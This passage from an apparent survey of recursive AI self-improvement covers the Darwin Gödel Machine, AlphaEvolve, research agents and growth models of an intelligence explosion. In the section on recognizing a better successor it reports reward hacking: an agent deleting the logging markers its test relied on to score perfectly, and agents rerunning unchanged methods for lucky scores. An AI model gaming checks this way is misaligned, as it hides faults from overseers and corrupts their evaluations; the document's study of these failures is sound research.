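In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied this loop to a program that edits itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine makes a change and measures the result on programming tasks, whereas Schmidhuber's machine would look for a proof.

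The program is a coding agent, a language model connected to ordinary code that gives it instructions and tools. The first version had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. In each round, a separate model read the records of a task the agent had failed and suggested a general improvement, which the agent then wrote into its own code. If the new version could still edit code, it joined the collection. The team tested promising versions on more tasks.

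To choose which agent to modify next, the system gave each one a weight:

*weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)*

Here *a* is the share of tasks the agent solved, and *n* is the number of working agents descended directly from it. An agent that solved half the tasks and has nine working direct descendants gets a weight of 0.05. An agent that solved a fifth of the tasks and has none gets 0.047, so the system is almost as likely to try it.

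Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot has programming exercises in several languages. They also ran three controls, each with one part of the method changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
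| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modify the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always modify the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The first control matters most here because it removes the recursion. The starting agent kept producing new agents but never used their improvements in its own work. The control still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, so almost two-thirds of the gain came from ordinary trial and error and the rest from recursion. The full system also broke its own code less often, with about 51 percent of the agents it produced still able to edit code, compared with about 33 percent in the control.

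The score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent, a considerably smaller gain than the rise to 38 percent on the 50 tasks used during the search.

One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000, or $275 per attempted change. A run of the control without recursion cost about $10,000. With an equal budget, the control could have made roughly twice as many attempts, although its gains had tapered off early.

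### What improved and what stayed fixed

All of these gains came from the code around the language model. The agent learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, to replace a single passage, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench, and the rule for choosing which agent to modify never changed. Zhang and colleagues say such a system could in principle rewrite its own training script and produce a new model, but they left this for later because of the expense.

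Their data show how much this omission can matter. In the Polyglot tests, the agents ran on o3-mini, a small OpenAI model. When the team switched the starting agent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its score rose from 14.2 to 32.0 percent, slightly above what the original agent had reached after 80 rounds of self-modification. The improved agent scored 33.3 percent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, barely better than the starting one. Zhang and colleagues describe this as evidence that the improvements generalize, which seems generous. Their SWE-bench results are much better evidence. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the improved agent scored 59.5 percent, compared with 19.0 percent for the starting agent.

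Later systems change other parts of the design:

- The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent partly by how well its descendants do, because an agent's own score can be a poor guide to what it will lead to.
- Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while it is working on a task. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes both of these systems.
- *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) has agents share their experience with one another.
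- Hyperagents, a 2026 system, can also edit the procedure that produces its modifications, which was fixed in the Darwin Gödel Machine. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits it with gains in several domains.

Hyperagents comes closest to the old idea of a program that improves its own method of improving. But editing that method is still a much smaller step than training a better model.

### How a 23 percent speedup became a 1 percent saving

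Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve found a faster way to divide up large matrix multiplications, the main arithmetic in a neural network. This made one heavily used piece of code 23 percent faster and reduced the training time of Gemini, Google's main language model, by 1 percent. AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini models, so this is a small but complete example of an AI system helping to build its successor.

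The saving was so much smaller than the speedup because the kernel accounts for only part of the training time. Suppose it takes a share *f* of the total. Running it 1.23 times as fast saves

*f × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.187 × f*

For the saving to be 1 percent, *f* must be about 5 percent, so even a kernel that took no time at all would have shortened training by only that much. Chan and colleagues say that training runs can now take three months or more, and 1 percent of three months is less than a day.

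AlphaEvolve could speed up other kernels too. Google DeepMind reports a speedup of up to 32.5 percent for FlashAttention, a fast method of computing attention. But if every part of a three-month run became 23 percent faster, the run would still take about 73 days.

The saving in engineers' time was larger. Google DeepMind says that optimizing a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. Meta's similar system, described in *KernelEvolve* (2025), cut development time from weeks to hours and made some production workloads 1.5 to 2 times faster. AlphaEvolve also found a way to schedule jobs that recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources worldwide.

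AlphaEvolve needed little theory to do this. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), nobody gave it details of the hardware, and it found the faster method just by measuring how long each version took to run. But people chose where to look. Alexander Novikov of DeepMind says in VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* that his team tries to identify the pieces that would have the most impact if sped up.

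### Agents that run whole research projects

Making a kernel faster is a well-defined problem, but researchers also have to decide which problems to work on and what would count as an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could do this too. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One was about controlling the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble its training data.

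For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, and separate funds for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the other 1 ("strong reject").

The agents' engineering was good. They reviewed the literature, debugged rented machines and used hundreds of GPU hours on experiments. None got stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, although nine of eleven collaborators had predicted before the runs that one would. The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the original authors' early ideas.

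But the agents gave up on those hypotheses after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. The agent working on the detector rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent its remaining 100-plus hours on a paper arguing that the approach doesn't work. AI reviewers repeatedly told both agents that their drafts weren't good enough. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

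Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But they repeated the detector project with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and got a similarly weak paper. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, so their result may already understate what agents can do.

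Agents did much better in a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. Several benchmarks measured each behaviour, and a method's score on each was the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

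*share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)*

A model that went from 60 to 70 percent would close a quarter of the gap to 100 percent. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. That mean is zero if any share is zero, so a method had to help on every benchmark. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each experiment took about half an hour of training on one chip, and the agents could read one another's results.

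The top-scoring method for each behaviour also reduced it on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human one for all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass the humans.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest wasn't fair. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150. But running an agent cost about $4 an hour and the researchers were paid $150, so the unfairness might not matter much to a company.

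In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the trained model scored 65 percent on an audit of its behaviour, compared with 72 percent for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. However, the search had optimized performance on the same kind of audit. Here an AI system did change the model itself, but it made Opus better behaved rather than better at research, so the improvement wasn't recursive.

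### Why the results differ

The agents in both studies ran mainly on Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference in models can't explain the different results. The main difference was the feedback. Chen's agents could easily run many experiments and got a score after each one, so a slightly better idea showed up as a slightly higher score. Kirgis's agents got reviews. A reviewer can correctly reject a paper without identifying which of many possible changes would lead to a good one.

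The standard of success was different too. A paper for a leading conference has to contribute something new, while Chen's agents had to improve on an untrained model and could do this with variations on published methods. For flattery, 98 percent of their methods used the same basic technique. When Chen and colleagues made two agents reject ideas that weren't novel enough, their methods scored at least as well on the benchmarks, but only one agent's methods did better in the behavioural audit.

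People had also done much of the difficult work in advance by choosing the behaviours and checking the benchmarks. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve likewise spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead it to valid solutions.

It's hard to say how much of AI development resembles each study. Chan and colleagues note that AI research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, so agents can test many changes quickly. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that AI progress may not depend on open-ended research. If developers can make most of their progress by improving known measures, the agents' poor judgment about open questions will matter less.

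### Recognizing a better successor

A propose-and-test loop can select only for what its test measures, and the best system doesn't always get the highest score, sometimes because of luck. If 150 methods are equally good and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score will be about 5 points too high on average. Chen's agents sometimes exploited this. The researchers flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and 26 of those involved rerunning an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

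A system can also get around the test. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues had the Darwin Gödel Machine work on a fault in which the model's output described tool use that hadn't happened. Their test detected the fault by looking for special markers in the agent's records. One version of the agent got a perfect score by removing the code that wrote the markers, which hid the fault from the test without fixing it. A version that didn't cheat scored 1.67 out of 2, so selecting by score alone would have favored the cheating version.

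Even when a system doesn't cheat, its test may cover too little. Chen and colleagues found that agents that optimized a single benchmark didn't produce methods that worked more widely. Google researchers had a related problem when they used AlphaEvolve to improve probes, small programs that monitor what happens inside Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve closed about half of the gap between a basic probe and the best possible performance. But the probes often did worse on fresh data than on the measure AlphaEvolve was optimizing, and people had to work out why before running it again.

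Recursion makes a bad test more harmful, because each system helps to choose the next one. If an agent gets better at passing tests without getting better at research, its successors inherit the mistake. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at modifying itself. This seems roughly true, but a control version that always modified the highest-scoring agent did worse than the full system, so the score did not reliably predict which agent would have the best descendants.

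Harder tasks may have no good score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a series of agents, each of which helps make the next one safe. The main risk it describes is that their research could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Everyone would then be confident in an unsafe successor. This could happen even if no agent tried to deceive anyone.

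AI judges may help, but we'd need to know that they judge well. The AI reviewers in the Kirgis study never accepted an agent's final draft, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Good tests may also take longer as systems improve. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so an experiment could no longer finish in half an hour.

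### What a theory would save

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a counterexample to the claim that recursive self-improvement needs a unified theory of intelligence. It improved its own ability to make improvements without any principles from which to calculate the effect of a change. Its language model had absorbed much of what people know about programming, which one could call a kind of theory. But this knowledge is nothing like a compact set of principles, and it was unreliable enough that nearly half of the new agents couldn't edit code. The experiment doesn't show that such a process can go on for long. It ran for 80 rounds with a fixed model, and Zhang and colleagues don't know whether more rounds would have continued to help.

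A theory could still make the process much faster. The Darwin Gödel Machine tested two new agents at a time, and each pair took about eight hours. If each agent had been a new model that took three months to train, the same 80 trials, run two at a time, would have taken ten years. A theory that identified the best agent in advance would have reduced this to one three-month training run.

In practice, nobody would search that way, because small models and scaling laws already narrow the choice. How much more a complete theory would shorten the search depends on how much time and compute a reliable test takes. A kernel can be tested by timing it, and the search takes days, so a theory couldn't save much time. A theory would help far more with changes that can be judged only after months of training a large model, or only by how well that model does research of its own.

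## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder

When an AI system improves itself, it becomes a better researcher, which makes the next improvement easier to find. But it has also used up an idea, and the remaining ideas are usually harder to find. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is larger.

Yudkowsky's main question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* is how much further improvement a gain will lead to when an AI uses its mental effort to get better at mental work. He calls this "returns on cognitive reinvestment".

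The pessimistic answer is his "intelligence fizzle". In many problems in computer science, the gain from an amount of work *w* grows only as log(*w*). With base-10 logarithms, a million units of work produce a gain of 6. If the AI adds those 6 units to its work, the gain becomes log(1,000,006), or about 6.000003, and the process has effectively stopped. However, this calculation adds the gain to the work only once. An AI that has learned to work twice as fast keeps working at that speed, so the gain continues to increase the amount of work it does.

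Yudkowsky's evidence for better returns comes from human evolution. Natural selection produced *Homo erectus* from the smaller-brained *Australopithecus*, and later *Homo sapiens* from *Homo erectus*. The later step did not take ten times as long as the earlier one, though we might expect it to if each gain in intelligence required exponentially more work. He admits in a footnote that this is "incredibly oversimplified", but says his longer analysis reaches roughly the same conclusion.

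Nobody knows how to measure the two steps. Brain volume went from roughly 450 cubic centimetres to 900 and then to 1,350. Both steps added the same volume, but the first was a doubling and the second only a 50 percent increase, and we can't tell from either figure how much intelligence the extra volume added. Selection for intelligence may also have been stronger during the later step, once our ancestors had language and politics. And evolution lacked the feedback that recursive self-improvement relies on, since cleverer apes did not become better at designing brains. At best, the evidence shows how quickly the steps became harder for evolution, and that rate might be very different for an engineer.

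### The case for diminishing returns

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. According to the summary quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet denies that general intelligence exists, because a brain is only one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He thinks that our environment now limits our intelligence more than our brains do, and that most of our intelligence is stored in our civilization. A cleverer brain in the same surroundings would therefore gain much less than we might expect. According to Mind Matters (2018), he expects intelligence to grow linearly, as he thinks science does.

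Chollet also complained that believers in an explosion treat intelligence as a superpower for shaping the environment. In the response that MIRI published, Yudkowsky called this "a good description of a human from the perspective of a chimpanzee". An environment that limits one kind of mind may not limit another much. This is a good reply to the claim that the environment sets a fixed limit, but it doesn't show that gains in intelligence produce results quickly.

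The comparison with science has a more specific weakness. Once AI systems do AI research, a discovery that halves the computation each system needs lets a company run twice as many of them on the same chips, whereas a discovery in physics doesn't produce more physicists. AI research could therefore accelerate even if science advances steadily.

CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, published a related argument based on computational complexity, the study of how much more we can achieve with more computation. Its author finds it very plausible that designing machines will have diminishing returns like those in chess. This is a fair objection to Good's "unquestionably". But chess ratings use a logarithmic scale, on which a 400-point lead means expected odds of about ten to one at any level of play. Each equal gain in rating therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor, so whether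 the returns look poor depends partly on whether we measure them in rating points or in odds.

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the burden of proof lies with anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In one of Bostrom's models, by contrast, it doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad warns against projecting such curves from a period of rapid growth. A 1960 model fitted the growth of the world's population and predicted an infinite population in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the projections he cites level off at around 11 billion.

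He is right that a good fit to the past isn't enough. But he is arguing against a very strong claim, that growth continues until machines exceed us by as much as we exceed mice. The claim that growth accelerates for a shorter period would need less evidence, and such a period could still matter a great deal.

Thorstad's main reason for expecting a slowdown is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easily fooled fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs, and by the 2000s the same amount led to less than one. He also cites a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in this field fell eighteenfold, and the doublings continued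 only because the industry put in far more labour and money.

The semiconductor figures can support the case for an explosion, even though the rise in research effort looks like strong evidence against one. Effort rose eighteenfold over 43 years, which is about four doublings. At one doubling every two years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times in the same period, or about five times for each doubling of effort. If every doubling of capacity had also doubled the number of chip researchers, the supply of research would have grown much faster than the difficulty of improving chips.

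Chips did not design their successors, and drug research seems to have had far worse returns than chip research. But falling research productivity alone can't rule out an intelligence explosion. We also need to know whether research gets harder faster than the supply of researchers grows.

### The basic growth model

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make this comparison precise in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assume that AI does all AI research and the number of chips stays fixed, so every gain comes from software.

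In a toy example, one AI writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes 4.5, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress accelerates. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last.

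The general version uses the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort spent so far doubles. The time each doubling takes follows in four steps:

1. For efficiency to double once, total effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Since each total is 2^(1/r) times the one before, the extra effort for each doubling is also 2^(1/r) times the extra effort for the last.
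3. Meanwhile, efficiency has doubled, so the same chips do twice as much research per month.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

If the first doubling takes one month, the model gives these results:

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time to 32 times the efficiency | Time to about 1,000 times | Time to about a million times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
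| 0.7 | 35% longer | 10 months | 4.5 years | 91 years |
| 1 | the same | 5 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 4 months | 6.3 months | 8.3 months |

Progress accelerates only if r is above 1. Below that, each doubling of software efficiency takes longer than the last, but progress can still be fast. If r were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, software would become 32 times more efficient in the first ten months. Forethought's rough guess is that full automation would cut the doubling time from about six months to a month or two.

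When r is above 1, the model predicts infinite growth in a finite time. With r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings take a total of 9.2 months, for the same reason that Solomonoff's halving series adds up to four years. This idealized result assumes that r never changes and that each gain starts helping immediately. Physical limits would eventually stop the process, and Ord shows that growth to infinity also requires the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero. We can therefore use the model to judge whether growth is speeding up, but not to predict where it ends.

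The four steps also assume that twice as many researchers do twice as much. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that adding more agents and compute leads to more repetition and loss. To include this, we can suppose that twice as many researchers make progress only 2^λ times as fast, where λ is between 0 and 1. If we measure r from a field's history, it already reflects such losses, and each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. The threshold stays at r = 1, but doubling times change more gradually. With r = 1.2 and λ = 0.5, for example, each doubling is 6 percent shorter than the last instead of 11 percent. Millions of similar AI systems might also duplicate one another's work much more than human researchers do, in which case historical values of r would be too high.

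### What the data say about r

Economists estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubled every 9 months while effort doubled every 12.6 months, r would be 1.4.

Forethought relies mainly on estimates by Epoch AI. For image recognition, where efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, Epoch's median estimate of r is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4 (the 5th to 95th percentiles). Its central estimates in other areas are:

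- 0.8 for computer chess
- 1.1 for linear programming, a common type of optimization problem
- 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning systems use data
- 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems

Eth and Davidson give these other areas less weight because they are less relevant to leading AI systems. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares published figures, including a later estimate for language models of 1.89, with a range from 1.07 to 3.21.

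Most of these numbers are above 1, so acceleration is a serious possibility. But the estimates have problems that the stated ranges don't fully reflect. Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers in a field, ignoring changes in their ability and in the computers they used. If researchers made faster progress partly because they had more chips for experiments, AIs doing research with a fixed number of chips would make less progress than these estimates suggest. The image recognition figures also measure the compute needed to train a system, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to use one. Eth and Davidson acknowledge this, but point out that developers can use the compute they save on training to produce a more capable system.

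### How strong the loop is today

The basic model begins after AI has taken over all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues estimate how strong the feedback is while people still do much of it. They multiply three quantities:

*strength = return to research × extra research effort from better AI × extra capability from better algorithms*

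Each is an elasticity, roughly the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 percent. If their product is above 1, progress accelerates even with no more people or chips. In the basic model, research effort rises in proportion to efficiency, so the last two quantities multiply to 1 and the strength is r.

The paper puts the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the main research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, a gain of about 4.5 points must therefore double research effort, which works out to roughly 15 percent more effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's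 research about 15 percent more productive.

The actual figure is probably lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear overall effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Even a fourfold gain would be only 9 percent per point, which makes the loop a little over half as strong as it needs to be. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also cite a survey of technical workers who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or about 2 to 4 percent per point.

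But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of those points would have added about 19 percent, which is above the threshold. The paper notes that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and concludes that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

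The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical, estimating in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In his chart of the loop's strength, he refers readers to the same economic model. If the loop is at a tenth to a fifth of the threshold, the values above imply that those 16 points raised research effort by only about 28 to 64 percent.

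Naam assumes in his estimate that AI helps much less with real research than benchmarks suggest, and that higher scores bring sharply diminishing benefits. He also argues that sustaining the current pace takes exponentially more resources, and that progress shows no sign of runaway acceleration. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* But the evaluation nonprofit METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*.

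Naam says he could be wrong and that we need better data. His estimate also describes a loop in which people still do much of the work. If r is near or above 1, most of the gap could close as AI takes over the remaining tasks. So his figure is a good reason to doubt that an explosion is under way, but a weaker reason to doubt that one could happen later.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also describes a "growth spurt", an acceleration that could begin and then stop. AI may be good at improving only some parts of training, and the total saving can never exceed those parts' share of the cost, as with AlphaEvolve's faster kernel. Once AI has made most of that saving, progress stalls until it can improve the other parts. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed on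 that chip.

### Many weak researchers and one strong one

In the basic model, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore treats research as many different tasks that help one another. AI can improve in *capability*, the share of these tasks it can do at all, and in *efficiency*, how much work it does per unit of compute on the tasks it can do. An explosion requires both to grow quickly.

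If only efficiency grows, the tasks that still need people limit total research output. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how easily one task can substitute for another, an AI that can do half of the tasks can raise output to at most about six times what people could produce alone, even with unlimited compute. If it can do 90 percent of them, the limit is about 370 times. If only capability grows, the company must spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

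Tadepalli estimates separate returns for each, and both must be above 1. For efficiency, he divides a growth rate of 0.92 (about 2.5-fold a year) by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86 (about 2.4-fold a year). The result is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

The share of research tasks that AI can do is much harder to observe. Tadepalli infers its growth from METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that an AI completes successfully half the time. He assumes that AI can do every research task below some length and none above it. He calculates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that people still do. He estimates a capability return of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22, after removing the progress that came from more training compute.

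He then drew values at random from the plausible range for each input. In 49 percent of 200,000 draws, both returns were above 1. He stresses that this isn't a 49 percent probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. He is more confident in another result, that efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of draws. The rate of efficiency progress was by far the largest source of uncertainty.

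The capability estimate is the more questionable of the two. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed mainly because of poor judgment, not because the projects were too long. If some research tasks are hard for reasons unrelated to length, agents with a longer time horizon may automate less of the remaining work than Tadepalli calculates. He also leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments.

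### Fast progress without self-amplification

We might hope to detect an intelligence explosion early by watching how fast AI improves. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, explains why this could mislead us. He defines a reproduction number, similar to the one for an infectious disease:

*R = χ × a / σ*

Here *a* is how much a small gain in AI capability could increase the productivity of later research, and χ is the fraction of that increase that survives review, testing and deployment. The hardening rate, σ, is how much harder the same gain makes further progress. Suppose a small gain could make research 10 percent more productive, 60 percent of that increase survives, and further progress becomes 8 percent harder. R is then 6/8, or 0.75, so the effect of the gain shrinks from one round to the next. If the company gets better at using what its AI produces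 and 90 percent survives, R is 9/8, and the effect grows.

This formula doesn't include the overall pace of research. A company that buys more chips and hires more people makes improvements faster, but it also reaches the harder ones sooner. Progress can therefore be very fast even when R is below 1. R can also rise above 1 without anyone noticing, because the amplification is slow at first.

R can also be above 1 for the industry while it is below 1 for every company. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own improvements, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's published papers and tools. Their combined R is 1.1, so improvements grow as they pass between the companies.

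Burtsev expects that within any one approach to AI, the growing difficulty of further improvements will eventually outweigh the help from better models. In his main example, σ rises without limit as capability nears the approach's maximum, so R falls towards zero. His numbers are illustrative rather than estimates, so we can't tell from them whether R is above 1 today. But he does identify what to measure, namely how much each new model helps with later research and how quickly the remaining improvements are getting harder.

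### What a theory of intelligence would change

None of these papers models a theory of intelligence directly. Burtsev comes closest, saying that a major scientific advance could extend the limit of an approach, change how quickly progress gets harder, or strengthen the feedback. We can still infer from the basic model what a theory might do, but these inferences are not published results.

A theory could give a single jump in efficiency. Suppose AI does all the research, r is 0.7, and the next doubling of software efficiency would take a month. A theory then makes the software ten times more efficient overnight. If it does this by supplying improvements that researchers would have found later anyway, only the harder ones remain, and the next doubling takes 2.7 months. If the gain comes from elsewhere and leaves the other improvements as easy to find as before, the next doubling takes three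 days. But each doubling still takes 35 percent longer than the last, so the ninth takes about a month again.

The first eight of those doublings take less than three months and multiply efficiency by another factor of 256. This would be fast progress, even though it would not sustain itself. If nothing else slowed the process down, a jump could therefore matter a great deal without changing r.

For growth to keep accelerating, the theory would have to raise r above 1 and keep it there. Reducing the effort for every improvement by the same factor isn't enough. Suppose a theory replaces nine out of ten experiments, so that every future improvement needs a tenth of the effort. All later doublings happen ten times sooner, but progress still slows down because r is still 0.7, so each doubling needs 2.7 times as much effort as the one before.

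To reverse this, the theory would have to reduce the factor of 2.7 to less than 2. Its savings would have to grow with each doubling, from about a quarter of the effort on the next one to 45 percent on the one after that and 95 percent by the tenth. This might happen if each generation of AI extended the theory, or if the theory opened up a much larger range of designs to improve. In Tadepalli's model, a theory that only let AI do more kinds of research task might not help much, because efficiency is more likely to be the constraint.

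The partial theories that developers already use show both effects. Correcting the balance between model size and training data was a one-time gain, and Tadepalli lists it among the easy gains that AI research has already used up. The μP rules are more promising, because tuning a small network instead of a large one saves more compute as the largest models grow. But they apply only to settings such as the learning rate, and a theory that raised r would also have to save increasing amounts of work in the search for new ideas.

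## How long one generation takes, and which delays a theory could remove

A research team that always had the right idea would still have to wait for its next model to train. Chan and colleagues say slow processes like this could hold back an intelligence explosion, but that there is no direct evidence on how much. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times. Without such reports, we have to reason from rough figures for each stage.

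### Why faster ideas save so little time

Suppose a generation takes 180 days, divided equally between ideas and coding, experiments, and the final training run with its checks. These numbers are illustrative, chosen to make the arithmetic easy:

| | Ideas and coding | Experiments | Final training and checks | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 days | 60 days | 60 days | 180 days | – |
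| AI makes the first stage ten times faster | 6 | 60 | 60 | 126 | 1.4 times |
| A theory also removes 90% of the experiments | 6 | 6 | 60 | 72 | 2.5 times |
| The first two stages take no time at all | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 3 times |

AI that thinks ten times faster shortens the generation by less than a third. A theory of intelligence helps more because it removes waiting time as well as thinking time. But as long as the last stage takes 60 days, no theory can make the generation more than three times as fast.

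Even a 2.5-fold speedup in generations makes a large difference as improvements compound. If each generation makes the software 50 percent more efficient, 180-day generations multiply efficiency by about 2.3 in a year, while 72-day generations multiply it by about 7.8. This assumes that improvements don't get harder to find, though they probably do.

The example favors the theory by assuming that removing 90 percent of the experiments removes 90 percent of the time they take. But if a company runs 100 experiments side by side for 60 days, cancelling 90 of them saves a great deal of compute but no time. A theory saves time only when it removes a step that other steps have to wait for, such as a first round of tests that determines what to try in the second.

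Companies can also overlap the stages by starting experiments for the next model while the current one trains. New models then arrive more often than every 180 days. However, the older system has to do that early work because its more capable successor isn't ready yet.

In practice, the stages are unlikely to take equal time. Training alone can take three months or more. For experiments, we have figures for compute rather than time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs, with similar proportions at Chinese companies.

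### Whether more researchers can make up for limited compute

If AI supplied millions of researchers but the number of chips stayed the same, experiments could become the main constraint. The AI researchers would also need chips to run on. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

Optimists think clever researchers need fewer experiments because they choose them better and learn more from small ones, but pessimists think even the ideas of very clever people or machines eventually need expensive tests.

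The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how much the ratio between two inputs changes when their relative price changes. If researchers become 10 percent more expensive relative to compute, a company minimizing its costs will use about 20 percent more compute per researcher when σ is 2, but only about 5 percent more when σ is 0.5. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1, because enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements when σ is below 1. With complements, adding researchers without adding compute helps less and less, and total output approaches a ceiling.

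Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and analysed them in two ways.

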